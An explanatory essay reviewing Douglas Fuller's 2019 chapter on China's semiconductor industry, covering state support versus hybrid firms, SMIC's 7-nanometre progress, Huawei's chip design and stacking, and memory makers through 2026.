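# Douglas Fuller on growth and limited catch-up in China's semiconductor industry

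## What the chapter asks and how the chip industry works

A chip, or integrated circuit, is an electronic circuit on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. China's government has spent decades trying to build an industry that makes chips as well as anyone. Douglas Fuller (2019), in *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, argued that government support had made the industry much larger without bringing it near the technical frontier. Most of the support went to state-owned firms, which generally failed to advance. The substantial technical progress came from "hybrids", firms that operate from China but have offshore owners and financing. Fuller expected little change because the newest policies still favoured state-owned firms and made it harder for other firms to expand.

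Fuller is a political scientist with a doctorate from MIT. He worked at City University of Hong Kong when the chapter appeared and is now an associate professor at Copenhagen Business School. His book *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016) covers Chinese firms and the politics of China's technological development more widely.

The chapter is the seventh of ten in *Policy, Regulation, and Innovation in China's Electricity and Telecom Industries* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), edited by the economists Loren Brandt and Thomas Rawski. The editors object that existing commentary tends both to dismiss Beijing's industrial policy as useless and to fear it as a menace, sometimes on the same page. They partly blame academic habits, because political scientists follow policies but neglect their results, while economists study results without tracing them to policies. So they recruited researchers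 from several disciplines, combined documents with fieldwork, and set four groups of questions. How does the Chinese state promote innovation, and can specific results be linked to specific policies? Do its rules lead firms to invest sensibly or wastefully? How far have quality, cost and productivity moved toward the best in the world? What do these industries imply for innovation in China as a whole?

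The chapter's questions are part of an old dispute over how far governments should direct industry. One camp wants governments to provide schools, courts and basic research and leave the choice of firms and technologies to the market. The other believes that a state can speed up development by aiming grants, tax concessions and trade protection at selected industries, and it counts Taiwan's push into electronics and chips among its successes. China does some of both but increasingly favors targeted support. Its chip industry is an awkward case for the second camp. Brandt and Rawski name it as the obvious example of a priority sector that stayed uncompetitive despite determined and expensive support.

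The same book reports that State Grid, a state-owned company, leads the world in high-voltage power transmission. Pollitt highlighted the contrast with chips in his review of the volume. The question for the chip chapter is therefore why a state that could reach the frontier in power transmission could not do so in chips, which is narrower than whether Chinese industrial policy works.

### How a chip gets made

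Part of the answer depends on how firms make chips. In a later article, *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (2021), Fuller divides the work into three blocks: design, fabrication, and assembly and testing.

Chip design starts with a decision about what the chip should do inside a larger product. Engineers then describe the circuit in more and more concrete terms, starting with how it behaves, then how data move through it, and then which logic gates carry out each operation. They turn this description into a layout of physical components and connections, stored in a computer file that the factory uses as a blueprint. The critical input is design software, called electronic design automation (EDA), and a vendor whose programs cover the whole sequence has an advantage over one whose programs cover a single task.

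Fabrication turns the file into circuitry. The factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that will yield many chips, and repeats three main processes on it:

- **Deposition** lays a film of material on the wafer.
- **Lithography** uses light to print the pattern of the circuit.
- **Etching** removes the material that the pattern marks as unwanted.

According to Fuller, these processes are repeated fifty or more times to produce bare, unprotected chips called dies. The most critical input at this stage is capital equipment, meaning the machines that carry out each process and inspect the results. The factory also needs very pure silicon and chemicals.

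Much of the difficulty comes from the number of repetitions. In a hypothetical process with fifty rounds, if each round leaves 99 percent of the dies intact and failures are independent, about 60 percent of the dies survive all fifty (0.99 to the power of 50). If each round leaves 99.9 percent intact, about 95 percent survive. This final share is called the yield, and it can differ widely between two factories with the same machines because small improvements at each step compound. A factory makes these improvements largely through experience, which a government can't simply buy.

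In assembly and testing, workers and machines put each die into a package that protects it and connects it to other components, then check that it works. This block needs capital equipment too, but it is generally the least technologically advanced of the three.

Engineers group fabrication processes into generations called process nodes and name them in nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. A smaller number means a more advanced process, because finer features allow more transistors (the switches that make up a circuit) to fit in the same area. A chart from Brookings (2020) lists nodes of 90, 65, 40, 28, 20, 16, 10, 7 and 5 nanometres. When Fuller wrote in March 2021, 5 nanometres was the most advanced process in mass production. The newest nodes at any given time are called the leading edge, and older ones, usually 28 nanometres and above, are called mature. Mature nodes are still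 useful because many products don't need the finest features.

Leading-edge chip factories are so complex and expensive that, according to Brookings, only a few can operate at a profit. Many companies avoid the cost by dividing the work. A fabless firm, such as Qualcomm in the United States, designs chips and pays another company to make them. A foundry, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes chips to other firms' designs. Intel has long designed and made its own chips.

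This division makes it harder to judge a country's chip industry as a whole. A Chinese fabless firm can sell an excellent chip that a Taiwanese foundry made on Dutch and American machines. The sale is evidence of skill in design, but it reveals very little about Chinese fabrication. One has to judge each block, the software and the machines separately.

Catching up is a different goal from self-sufficiency. A WTO report on global value chains found that every economy's chip sector depends on foreign technology and materials. China's aims go beyond catching up. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes an effort worth hundreds of billions of dollars to build a domestic industry with competitive firms in virtually every segment.

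### Growth, upgrading and catch-up

The chapter's title names three things that are easily confused. The simplest is growth, which means more output, revenue and factories, but it is also the weakest evidence of technical progress. Fuller cites figures showing that China's chip industry produced $109 billion of output in 2019, with 39 percent from design, 28 percent from fabrication, and 33 percent from assembly and testing, the least demanding of the three. Ding (2023) also points out in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* that counts of domestic production include the plants Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run in China, so a new foreign plant raises the national figure even if no Chinese firm learns anything from it.

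Brandt and Rawski follow the economists Richard Nelson and Nathan Rosenberg in saying that a firm upgrades when it masters products and processes that are new to it, whether or not anyone else already has them. A foundry that gets a 40-nanometre process running for the first time has upgraded, even if a competitor did so years before.

A firm catches up only if it narrows the gap with the world's leaders, so its success depends partly on how fast those leaders advance. The invented example below follows a local foundry and a world leader over six years. The leader reaches a new node every two years and the local firm every three.

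| | At the start | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Local firm's output | 10,000 wafers a month | 30,000 wafers a month |
| Local firm's best node | 90 nm | 40 nm |
| Leader's best node | 40 nm | 16 nm |
| Gap in nodes | 2 | 3 |
| Gap in years | 4 | 6 |

The local firm has tripled its output and advanced two nodes, from 90 to 65 and then to 40 nanometres. In the same period the leader has advanced three nodes. The local firm now runs a process that the leader introduced six years earlier, compared with four years at the start, so it has fallen further behind despite growing and upgrading. If the leader had stopped at 28 nanometres, the gap would have shrunk to one node without the local firm doing anything differently.

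This is likely to happen in the chip industry. Rho, Lee and Kim (2015) looked at both market shares and technology in *Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* and reached the conclusion in their title four years before Fuller. They attribute it partly to frequent innovations that each build on the last, which puts latecomers at a disadvantage. Fuller emphasizes which firms get state support. The two explanations are compatible, but rapid innovation hurts every latecomer alike, so it can't explain why some firms in China advanced while others, with more help from the state, did not.

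Fuller accepts that China's chip industry has grown and that it has upgraded, though mostly in the hybrids, but he finds its catch-up limited. He seems to have held to that view. In a talk at Georgetown University, given after his move to Copenhagen, he argued that the evidence fits the critics of China's high-tech policies, who see capital-intensive plans that induce more production without much technological catch-up.

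### How to measure the distance

Technical level is the most direct of the three measures used in the chapter and the editors' introduction. Fuller traces the gap between Chinese and leading foreign fabrication from 1979 to 2012 and compares Chinese firms with global leaders in each segment. In the editors' summary, none of his ratings is higher than "intermediate".

The editors, Brandt and Rawski, prefer sales abroad as evidence because foreign customers have no reason to do Beijing a favour. They find that China's chip output had grown without much penetration of overseas markets. This test is a bit harsh for a component, because a phone maker in China can put a Chinese chip into a handset and ship it to Europe, and trade statistics will count only the phone. Brandt and Rawski also report that the push to innovate in chips had run into difficulty in the domestic market. Domestic sales are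 a flawed measure too, because the state can create them by buying the chips itself. Fuller evidently took this seriously, since the chapter has tables on chip design firms and state procurement for both 2011 and 2015.

Financial return is the third yardstick, and Fuller describes the industry's returns as low. Taken alone, this is the hardest of the three to interpret, because low returns could mean either that officials backed the wrong firms or that the country was paying the cost of entering a difficult industry. The editors concede that innovation is inherently wasteful, and they cite the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument that a system which looks inefficient at every moment may still perform better in the long run. Poor returns count against the policy mainly if technical ability, the first yardstick, fails to follow.

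A fourth measure, total factor productivity, would have been useful. It compares output with all the labour, capital and materials that go into it, and the editors regard it as the best single gauge of upgrading. They show that its growth across Chinese industry fell from 2.25 percent a year in 2003–08 to 0.38 percent in 2008–13. But they could not isolate the data for chip firms, so this slowdown, the basis for much of the introduction's pessimism, is at best indirect evidence about chips.

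### When the evidence stops

Cambridge University Press put the chapter online on 8 June 2019, but most of its material is several years older. Brandt and Rawski signed their acknowledgments in September 2018. The comparison of fabrication technology stops at 2012, the figures on China's share of world fabrication capacity stop at 2015, and those on the revenue of Chinese design firms stop at 2016. Only the comparison of chip consumption with production runs to 2018. The chapter is therefore strongest as a description of the years up to about 2016, and its account of later years is closer to a forecast.

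In May 2019, when the book was in production and a few weeks from publication, the US government put the telecom equipment maker Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. American controls had briefly threatened the survival of Huawei's smaller rival ZTE in the spring of 2018, but Fuller later described the Huawei listing as the turning point after which China put much more effort into domestic alternatives across the whole supply chain. The 2019 chapter therefore deals with an industry that could still buy most of what it needed from abroad, and the limits Fuller found were mainly domestic. The state gave most of its support to firms that used it poorly, and restricted the ones that might have done better.

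## Why state support brought growth but little technical advance

Fuller's explanation depends on who owns a chip firm and who finances it. Fuller divides the firms in China's industry into three groups:

- Purely domestic manufacturers have Chinese owners and Chinese money. The ones the state supported were mostly its own.
- Multinational subsidiaries are the Chinese operations of foreign companies such as Motorola.
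- Hybrids are based in China but owned and funded offshore. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), now China's largest foundry, started as one.

The theory behind this grouping predates the chapter and appears in *Creating Ladders out of Chains* (Fuller 2005), an MIT doctoral thesis that drew on 323 interviews with people in business and government, most of them in 2001 and 2002. Because technology firms tend to exaggerate, Fuller checked their claims with their suppliers, customers and investors.

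Together, the two works argue that the state steers money, technology and customers to domestic firms, mostly its own. These firms get the help whether or not they learn anything, so they build factories and learn little. Multinationals have the skills but no particular reason to develop them in China. Hybrids are under pressure to improve and want to do it in China, so in this account most of the technical progress comes from them.

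### Which firms the state helped

The chapter names four kinds of support: technical education, investment funds, imported technology and steered demand. Only education was open to all firms, because any firm can hire state-trained engineers. Hybrids may have gained the most from it. In the early 2000s China produced up to fifteen times as many engineering graduates a year as Taiwan. Fuller found that SMIC and a similar foundry, Grace, preferred new graduates to engineers from state-owned plants, who tended to bring bad habits.

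Investment went mainly to state-owned firms. In the 1990s the government ran two large projects, 908 and 909, to modernise chip fabrication. Project 908 cost 2 billion yuan and centred on Huajing, a state-owned group in Wuxi. Project 909 cost 10 billion yuan, about $1.25 billion, and centred on Huahong, a new group jointly owned by a central ministry and Shanghai's government.

Imported technology took the same route. The American company Lucent gave Huajing a manufacturing process and a library of chip designs, largely because it hoped to sell telephone equipment to Chinese state-owned customers. NEC of Japan supplied the technology for Huahong's factory and invested $200 million for a 28.6 percent stake in it.

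The state steered demand by acting as a customer. Fuller thinks this was particularly damaging because a firm with a guaranteed buyer can profit from skills it already has. Several firms outside the state sector, including a few foreign ones, stopped upgrading once they started selling to the government. In Fuller's phrase, they went from "upgrading champs to procurement chumps". These cases help separate the effect of state support from the effect of state ownership.

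The tax rebates that the government introduced for chip firms in 2000 were an exception to the pattern, since foreign firms collected at least half of them. But the exception was minor, because the rebates came to about $25 million at most, less than a third of one percent of the value of China's chip production.

### Why the help did so little good

The thesis relies on the economist János Kornai's idea of the soft budget constraint. A firm has one when it can expect somebody else to pay some of its bills. It will survive even if it falls behind its competitors, so it has less reason to keep up.

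Fuller argues that firms that can't go bankrupt usually do a bad job of learning new technologies. He considers the argument that this protection should make them freer to take the risk, and agrees that they sometimes try. But their managers are often officials whose superiors judge them by the firm's size and apparent modernity, which encourages them to buy impressive machines and neglect training. Fuller cites an estimate that Chinese state-owned firms spent one dollar on learning to use a technology for every ten they spent on buying it. Japanese and Korean firms did the reverse. He presents all this as likely rather than certain, since a state-owned firm can still upgrade.

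Huajing is the clearest case. The government approved the project in August 1990 and asked for a plant to process 12,000 wafers a month at 800 to 1,200 nanometres, which was behind the frontier even then. The plant took eight years to complete. Engineers from MIT visited in January 1998 and found it essentially empty, because Huajing didn't know what to make in it. Fuller visited that July and left convinced that China's chip industry was stillborn.

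That same year Huajing agreed to rent the plant to CSMC, a company registered in Hong Kong with links to the Taiwanese chip maker Mosel-Vitelic. CSMC turned it into a foundry for simple, cheap chips and filled it with orders. In 1999 CSMC took formal ownership through a joint venture in which it held 51 percent. A former manager told Fuller that CSMC used the same engineers as Huajing but managed them better.

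This case is about as close as the evidence gets to an experiment. The results improved under a new owner with the same plant and local engineers. But CSMC also brought a new business plan and a few experienced Taiwanese managers, so we can't conclude from it that the source of finance made the difference. CSMC also used a factory that the state had already paid for.

Huahong's problem, by contrast, was that NEC trained each Chinese engineer in a narrow task and kept knowledge of the whole process among its Japanese staff. In 2003 a potential customer asked about making chips at 350 nanometres, by then an old process, and discovered that the engineers in China couldn't run it without help from Japan.

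Officials at China's science ministry reviewed the project and concluded that it had missed all of its goals, which were to create Chinese intellectual property, build an internationally competitive company and train specialists. They complained that most of Huahong's managers were former government officials. They mainly recommended selling more chips to the government, but also wanted the firm to have more money. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019) similarly describes the partnerships and joint ventures of 1990 to 2002 as having limited success.

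### Why hybrids did better

The thesis splits domestic firms into two types, because the state flooded some with credit while its banks refused to lend to others. This gives four types of firm in total, which differ in how they are financed and in their reasons to build skills in China.

| Type of firm | Finance | Strategy centred on China? | Expected contribution to upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
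| Favoured domestic | Easy state credit and orders | Yes | Low |
| Neglected domestic | Very little | Yes | Low |
| Multinational subsidiary | Foreign, with discipline | No | Low to moderate |
| Hybrid | Foreign, with discipline | Yes | High |

Foreign investors impose discipline because they want their money back and monitor how it is used. One foreign venture capital firm in Shanghai refused to invest in any company more than three hours away by car, because it wanted to help run the companies it backed. By contrast, Shenzhen's state-backed venture fund was managed by local bureaucrats who stood to gain nothing from good investments. It put most of its money into the stock market and lost about $200 million of $250 million.

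Discipline pushes a firm to improve, but not necessarily in China, and a multinational may prefer to do its best work at home. Fuller's theory is that ethnic Chinese technologists supply the missing commitment to China. Some had returned from the United States, and others came from Taiwan or Hong Kong. They found it easier to operate in China than other foreigners did, and some told Fuller they wanted to help the country. He doesn't try to settle whether self-interest or patriotism mattered more.

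Fuller's count of research centres in computing and telecoms supports the claim that hybrids did more advanced work. Hybrids employed about 5,000 researchers in China, and other foreign firms employed about 15,000. But all eight hybrids were developing new products, and Microsoft was the only other foreign firm doing so. Most of the rest wrote code or adapted existing designs.

The part of the theory about ethnicity is weaker than the part about finance. A firm counts as having a China-based strategy if it meets two of three tests: it describes its strategy that way, its senior managers work in China, or its managers or owners are ethnic Chinese. A firm with ethnic Chinese managers already meets one test, so it isn't very surprising that every hybrid turned out to be ethnic Chinese. Fuller can reply that he found no other foreign firm that even described its strategy as China-based. But ethnicity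 clearly isn't enough to give a firm a China-based strategy, since TSMC is as ethnically Chinese as any hybrid and Fuller describes it as quite hostile to China.

SMIC is Fuller's best example of a hybrid. Its founders set it up in April 2000 with money from Goldman Sachs, several venture capital firms and other investors. They recruited experienced engineers from abroad to train local staff, aiming for two trainees per experienced engineer. By August 2002, SMIC had 700 to 800 local engineers, 470 engineers from Taiwan, and about 150 returnees and others from overseas. Fuller estimated that its technology was then one year behind the frontier.

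Chinese state banks also supported SMIC, lending it $765 million, about a third of its funding, before it listed in New York and Hong Kong in March 2004. The listing cut that proportion to about a quarter and left firms linked to the Chinese state with less than 17 percent of the shares. Both SMIC and Huajing had state support, but they differed in who controlled them and how much they depended on the state. Grace had better political connections than SMIC but progressed more slowly, which also suggests that connections don't explain a hybrid's success.

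These cases all concern fabrication. Fuller (2009) extended the argument to chip design in *China's national system of innovation and uneven technological trajectory*. He again found that hybrids drove development while close ties to the state weakened the incentive to innovate.

### Why the state kept doing it

The thesis gives some reasons why the government didn't change course after Huajing failed and SMIC succeeded. China's leaders had never chosen the hybrid route. Local governments had made it possible by competing for foreign investment, and hybrids came to lead only because the state's own projects had failed. The leaders still wanted national champions, and they were unwilling to accept the political consequences of reforming the state banks so that private firms could borrow.

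By 2019 Fuller thought the industry was locked into growth with low returns, because new policies continued to "lavish resources on state-owned firms" and held other firms back. The science ministry's review of Huahong shows how such a pattern can sustain itself. Officials saw a failure, concluded that the firm needed more orders and cash, and recommended more of the support that had weakened it.

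The new policies began with national guidelines for the chip industry in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, their stated goal was a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. The government backed them with the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which it has paid for in three tranches:

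- The first tranche, from 2014, went mostly to fabrication. Fuller notes that only 4.2 percent of it went to equipment and materials.
- The second followed in July 2019, two months after the Huawei listing, and gave much more to equipment.
- The government announced a third after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2022. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War*, gives the announced size as $143 billion. He adds that the government soon said it was scaling the plan back because of the cost of COVID-19, which he suspected might be a feint.

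Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan from 2015, covered chips and nine other industries. Brandt and Rawski object that the plan set detailed targets for output and market share but rarely mentioned cost and ignored returns on investment. Much of the money was to come from government guidance funds, which use public money to attract private capital. By early 2017 these funds had a combined size of 5.3 trillion yuan, more than four times China's 2015 spending on research and development projects, although they cover many industries and spend their money over several years.

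Private firms could in principle have benefited from this support, but Brandt and Rawski expected most of them to lose out because planners prefer large firms and banks consider private ones poor credit risks. They also report complaints that private firms often have to merge with loss-making state-owned ones.

In the editors' strongest statistical evidence, which covers 1998 to 2007, total factor productivity rose by an average of 20.8 percent in sectors where state-owned firms made less than half of the output, and fell by 11.7 percent in sectors where they made most of it. New firms in the state-dominated sectors lowered productivity on average, whoever owned them, so the editors suspected that connections mattered more than competence in determining which firms could enter.

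This fits Fuller's argument, but here too the editors' data don't separate out chip firms. The pattern is also only a correlation. State-owned firms are concentrated in certain industries, where productivity may have been weak for other reasons.

### Other explanations for the limited catch-up

Rho, Lee and Kim argue that rapid innovation holds latecomers back, but their explanation leaves out ownership. *Role of Science and Technology Institutions in Limited Catch-up* adds that the market for standard chips lacks the low-end niche where newcomers to many industries start, selling a cheap product that the leaders don't bother to make.

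CSMC is a partial counterexample, since it found plenty of customers with technology about ten years behind the frontier. But it sold manufacturing services and did not have to market standard chips of its own, so the point about those chips may still be right.

Fast technical change and soft state finance probably made each other's effects worse. When the government planned Huajing's new plant, it chose six-inch wafers, then the largest in the industry. Soft finance allowed the project to drift for eight years, and by the time the plant opened, eight-inch wafers were already mainstream. The delay might not have mattered much in a slower industry.

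Another objection is that failed projects can be useful. Brandt and Rawski mention a "successful failure", an attempt that misses its target but leaves behind skills that others can use. Huajing fits this description fairly well. It trained many of China's early chip engineers, and CSMC got a factory and a workforce from it. Grace's president first came to China through CSMC. If hybrids grew partly out of what the state had paid for, comparing their results with those of state-owned firms understates the state's contribution.

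Yin Li and William Lazonick put more weight on learning within Chinese firms. Huawei is the hardest case for Fuller because it is both private and domestic. Suppliers told him in the early 2000s that it was the one Chinese computer or telecom firm with real technical skill. Even so, he judged that its three thousand design engineers did, at best, detailed work based on other companies' products, and noted that the company sold mostly to the state.

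Fuller's thesis implies that a firm like that should have stagnated. Yet by 2021 he was calling its chip design arm, HiSilicon, formidable, and in an interview in *The State of China's Semiconductor Industry* (Kuo 2023) he said it was very capable.

Huawei may have got its discipline from customers. Brandt and Rawski describe how it built its abilities by selling telecom equipment first in smaller Chinese cities and then in Africa, where Beijing could not guarantee it orders. If so, foreign competition could put pressure on a Chinese firm, as offshore finance did.

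### Whether the three groups still fit

The classification worked well for the firms Fuller studied around 2002. It is much harder to apply now, partly because SMIC, the firm that best illustrated the hybrid theory, is no longer clearly a hybrid. By 2020 its main shareholders were state-owned, although it was still a listed company. The Hoover Institution's *China’s Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) names SMIC and Huahong among the main beneficiaries of state incentives, protectionist procurement and other conditions that sped up the industry's progress. The theory implies that losing its hybrid status should hurt SMIC's performance.

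Huawei is private but hardly independent of state policy. CSIS, a Washington think tank, said in the title of its analysis of Huawei's 2023 smartphone that China had handed the company the steering wheel in the chip race. The thesis handled such cases by counting any domestic firm with generous state finance and orders as "favoured", whatever its legal form. The chapter's three groups do not capture that distinction.

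Some newer firms fit even less well with the chapter's claim that only hybrids had delivered substantial advances. Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China’s Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, points to the memory makers CXMT, in Hefei, and YMTC, in Wuhan, and to the equipment maker SiCarrier, in Shenzhen. All three grew with local government backing, and Ho considers them competitive.

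Ho argues that local governments compete through the firms they subsidise. This wastes a lot of money, because weak firms keep expanding and push prices down. But the same price war forces capable firms to cut costs and improve, and the central government then adopts the winners as national champions. In Institut Montaigne's *China Trends #24* (2025), Jeremy Chih-Chen Chang describes a similar system as "market-driven but state-commanded", with local authorities acting like venture capitalists.

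Ho agrees with Fuller about the waste but disagrees about what follows from it. Fuller attributes both low returns and limited technical progress to a lack of pressure on the firms that got the money. Ho describes subsidised firms under heavy pressure from one another, so returns could stay low while technology improved. The evidence for this is still fairly thin, since the success of a few firms doesn't show how many others failed or what the successes cost.

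The competition may not last either. Ho reports that the central government has been encouraging mergers and price coordination among chip firms to deal with oversupply. If local champions improve because they compete with each other, consolidation could bring back the problem Fuller found at Huajing.

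## How far Chinese firms have come in chip design and fabrication

Brandt and Rawski report that Fuller rated the leading Chinese chip firms "intermediate" in two segments, foundry work and CMOS image sensors (camera chips), and found no more than "relatively low technology capability" in the others. These ratings don't specify how far the firms are behind the global leaders. An "intermediate" foundry could be three years behind TSMC or six, and firms within one segment can differ a lot.

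### HiSilicon

HiSilicon's phone processors appear to fall under "elsewhere", which is hard to reconcile with Fuller's praise for the company in 2021 and 2023.

The two judgements are consistent only if the "relatively low" grade describes Chinese design firms in general. That grade would have to cover both Huawei and its rival ZTE, whose chip design Fuller described as quite weak in his 2021 article. For HiSilicon alone in 2019, "relatively low" was probably wrong.

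Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, give some evidence that Huawei was good at chip design. Until American rules cut it off from TSMC in late 2020, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, alongside Apple, one of the first for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Large orders help a firm get early access, so this doesn't prove that Huawei's designs were good, but a weak design firm would have had little use for that access.

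Ahmad and Wagner also took apart the Kirin 9030, a recent Huawei phone processor, and compared how much work its cores do per clock cycle, which depends more on the design than on the factory. Huawei's best core is roughly level with an Arm design from 2021. Apple's 2020 core does 35 percent more per cycle than Huawei's, and Apple's latest does 60 percent more. HiSilicon is therefore a few generations behind the best designers, even ignoring the older process it has to use, and "intermediate" would be a fair grade for its design ability.

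### The 7-nanometre chip

According to Fuller, China had about 15 percent of the world's fabless sector and 12 to 13 percent of its fabrication capacity in March 2021. Foreign companies owned much of that capacity. SMIC's most advanced established process was 14 nanometres, while TSMC was mass-producing chips at 5 nanometres.

SMIC began shipping 7-nanometre chips in 2022, and in 2023 it made the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The phone attracted attention because SMIC had no EUV machines. The chip was a step back for Huawei, since TSMC had made the previous processor at 5 nanometres.

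DUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. Even with a layer of water under the lens to sharpen the image, one DUV exposure can't print lines much closer together than about 80 nanometres, measured centre to centre. Factories get round this limit by building up a fine pattern in stages, which engineers call multi-patterning.

In one version, the factory exposes the same layer several times through different masks, so the later lines fall between the earlier ones. In another, it prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two narrow walls of film, which become the new pattern. Repeating the process produces four walls for each original line. Ahmad and Wagner inferred that SMIC's newest process uses this method to turn a pattern with 128-nanometre spacing into transistor parts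 32 nanometres apart.

Every extra stage takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, write in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. The dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each with DUV. They estimate that a Chinese factory uses 1.5 to 2 times as many lithography hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. For the 5-nanometre process that SMIC is developing, they cite estimates of costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and yields as low as 20 percent.

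The illustrative example below shows how much yield matters. Each wafer holds 100 chips, and the dollar figures are invented.

| Case | Cost of one wafer | Good chips | Cost per good chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent yield | $10,000 | 80 | $125 |
| 20 percent yield | $10,000 | 20 | $500 |
| 20 percent yield, wafer 45 percent dearer | $14,500 | 20 | $725 |

The lower yield raises the cost of a working chip far more than the higher wafer cost does. It also suggests that the 40 to 50 percent premium applies to processing a wafer, not to a working chip. With a 20 percent yield, the premium per working chip could be that small only if TSMC's yield were 30 percent or less, which isn't credible for a process it has run for years.

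Subsidies can cover the extra cost, but they don't replace the lost output. A factory with a 20 percent yield must process four times as many wafers as one with an 80 percent yield to make the same number of working chips, so it needs about four times the machine capacity.

Fuller's comments on the Mate 60 Pro, in the interview with Kuo, are also mainly about capacity. He already knew that HiSilicon could design such a chip, and the open question was where Huawei could get it made. SMIC had made it in a factory full of foreign machines. Fuller expected China's ability to add capacity at advanced nodes to be limited if it couldn't buy more advanced machines. Making a working chip is easier than making it efficiently at scale, so the phone was good evidence that SMIC could make the chip but weak evidence about its costs.

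### SMIC's position in late 2026

SMIC has since moved to a third version of its 7-nanometre process, called N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in the Kirin 9030 and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Node names have become unreliable for comparing processes, so analysts count the transistors that fit into a square millimetre. The figures below come from Ahmad and Wagner and from a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia by the research group Epoch AI.

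| Process | Millions of transistors per square millimetre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Several generations old |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | SMIC's best in mass production |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Estimate for a future process |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Used for Nvidia's Rubin chips |

Matching N6's density without EUV is an engineering achievement, but it doesn't bring equal performance. Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core on one standard test and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. The difference comes partly from Apple's better designs and partly from TSMC's newer processes.

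SMIC has upgraded several times, but TSMC has advanced too, and the gap between them in years has hardly changed. According to DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026), China's 7-nanometre chips are comparable to those TSMC released in 2018, which puts SMIC about four years behind when it first shipped them. In May 2026, Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put the gap at about five years. These estimates are too rough to show that SMIC is falling further behind, but they don't show it catching up either.

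The next steps look harder. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but only by using quadruple patterning on more layers, which would raise costs and leave less room for error. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

SMIC is still adding capacity. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the Kirin teardown, forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which it called a conservative estimate. There is no comparable public figure for yield, so the number of working chips is much less certain than the number of wafers.

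China's position is stronger at mature nodes, where the lack of EUV matters little. The Rhodium Group, a research firm cited by DW, estimates that China has about 30 percent of the world market for these older chips. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Customers in China supplied 90.8 percent of that revenue, so SMIC would still do badly on Brandt and Rawski's preferred test, sales abroad.

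### LogicFolding

Since SMIC can't shrink transistors as fast as TSMC, Huawei has started stacking them. Its chip chief, He Tingbo, announced a design method called LogicFolding in May 2026. It splits individual blocks of a processor across two dies and bonds the dies together, so signals have less distance to travel. Other companies already stack chips, but usually put memory on one layer and computing circuits on another.

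Huawei launched its first phone with a LogicFolding chip, the Mate 90 Pro Max, on 1 October 2026. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) describes the phone's Kirin 9050 Pro as the first mass-produced flagship processor to use the method fully. A teardown by the Chinese technology channel Geekerwan supports the basic claim. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) reports that each major block of the chip spans both of its stacked dies. Most of the main core's computing units sit on the upper die, with its fast memory directly below. Geekerwan identified the upper die as made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one on the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

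TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* summarises Huawei's July 2026 results. The company claims 55 percent more transistors in a given area and 41 percent better power efficiency without a new manufacturing process. In its tests, the stacked chip matched the Kirin 9030 Pro's performance at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. The power transistors use to switch rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut that power by about a third.

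Huawei's comparison with TSMC is much less convincing. Huawei says LogicFolding will give it chips of the 1.4-nanometre class by 2031, three years after TSMC plans to mass-produce them. It calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in the whole stack by the area of the package. By that method, two layers of N+3 would reach about 227 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N3P, although each layer is only half as dense. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a stacked AMD chip due in 2026 would reach 460 million by the same method, compared with Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

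Stacking also makes yield more important. An engineering professor quoted by TechSoda says Huawei bonds whole wafers together because export controls restrict the machines for attaching dies one at a time. A factory that bonds whole wafers can't discard the bad dies first. If 60 percent of the dies on each wafer work and the failures are independent, only 36 percent of the stacked pairs will have two working dies (0.6 × 0.6), even if the bonding never fails.

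### Memory

Memory makers depend less on the finest lithography than other chipmakers do. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and manufacturers improve flash largely by stacking more layers of storage cells. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory that a processor uses while it runs. Ho describes both companies as competitive, which is plausible for ordinary memory. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT and Samsung memory in different units of the same Huawei phone model, and CXMT's process was roughly one generation older.

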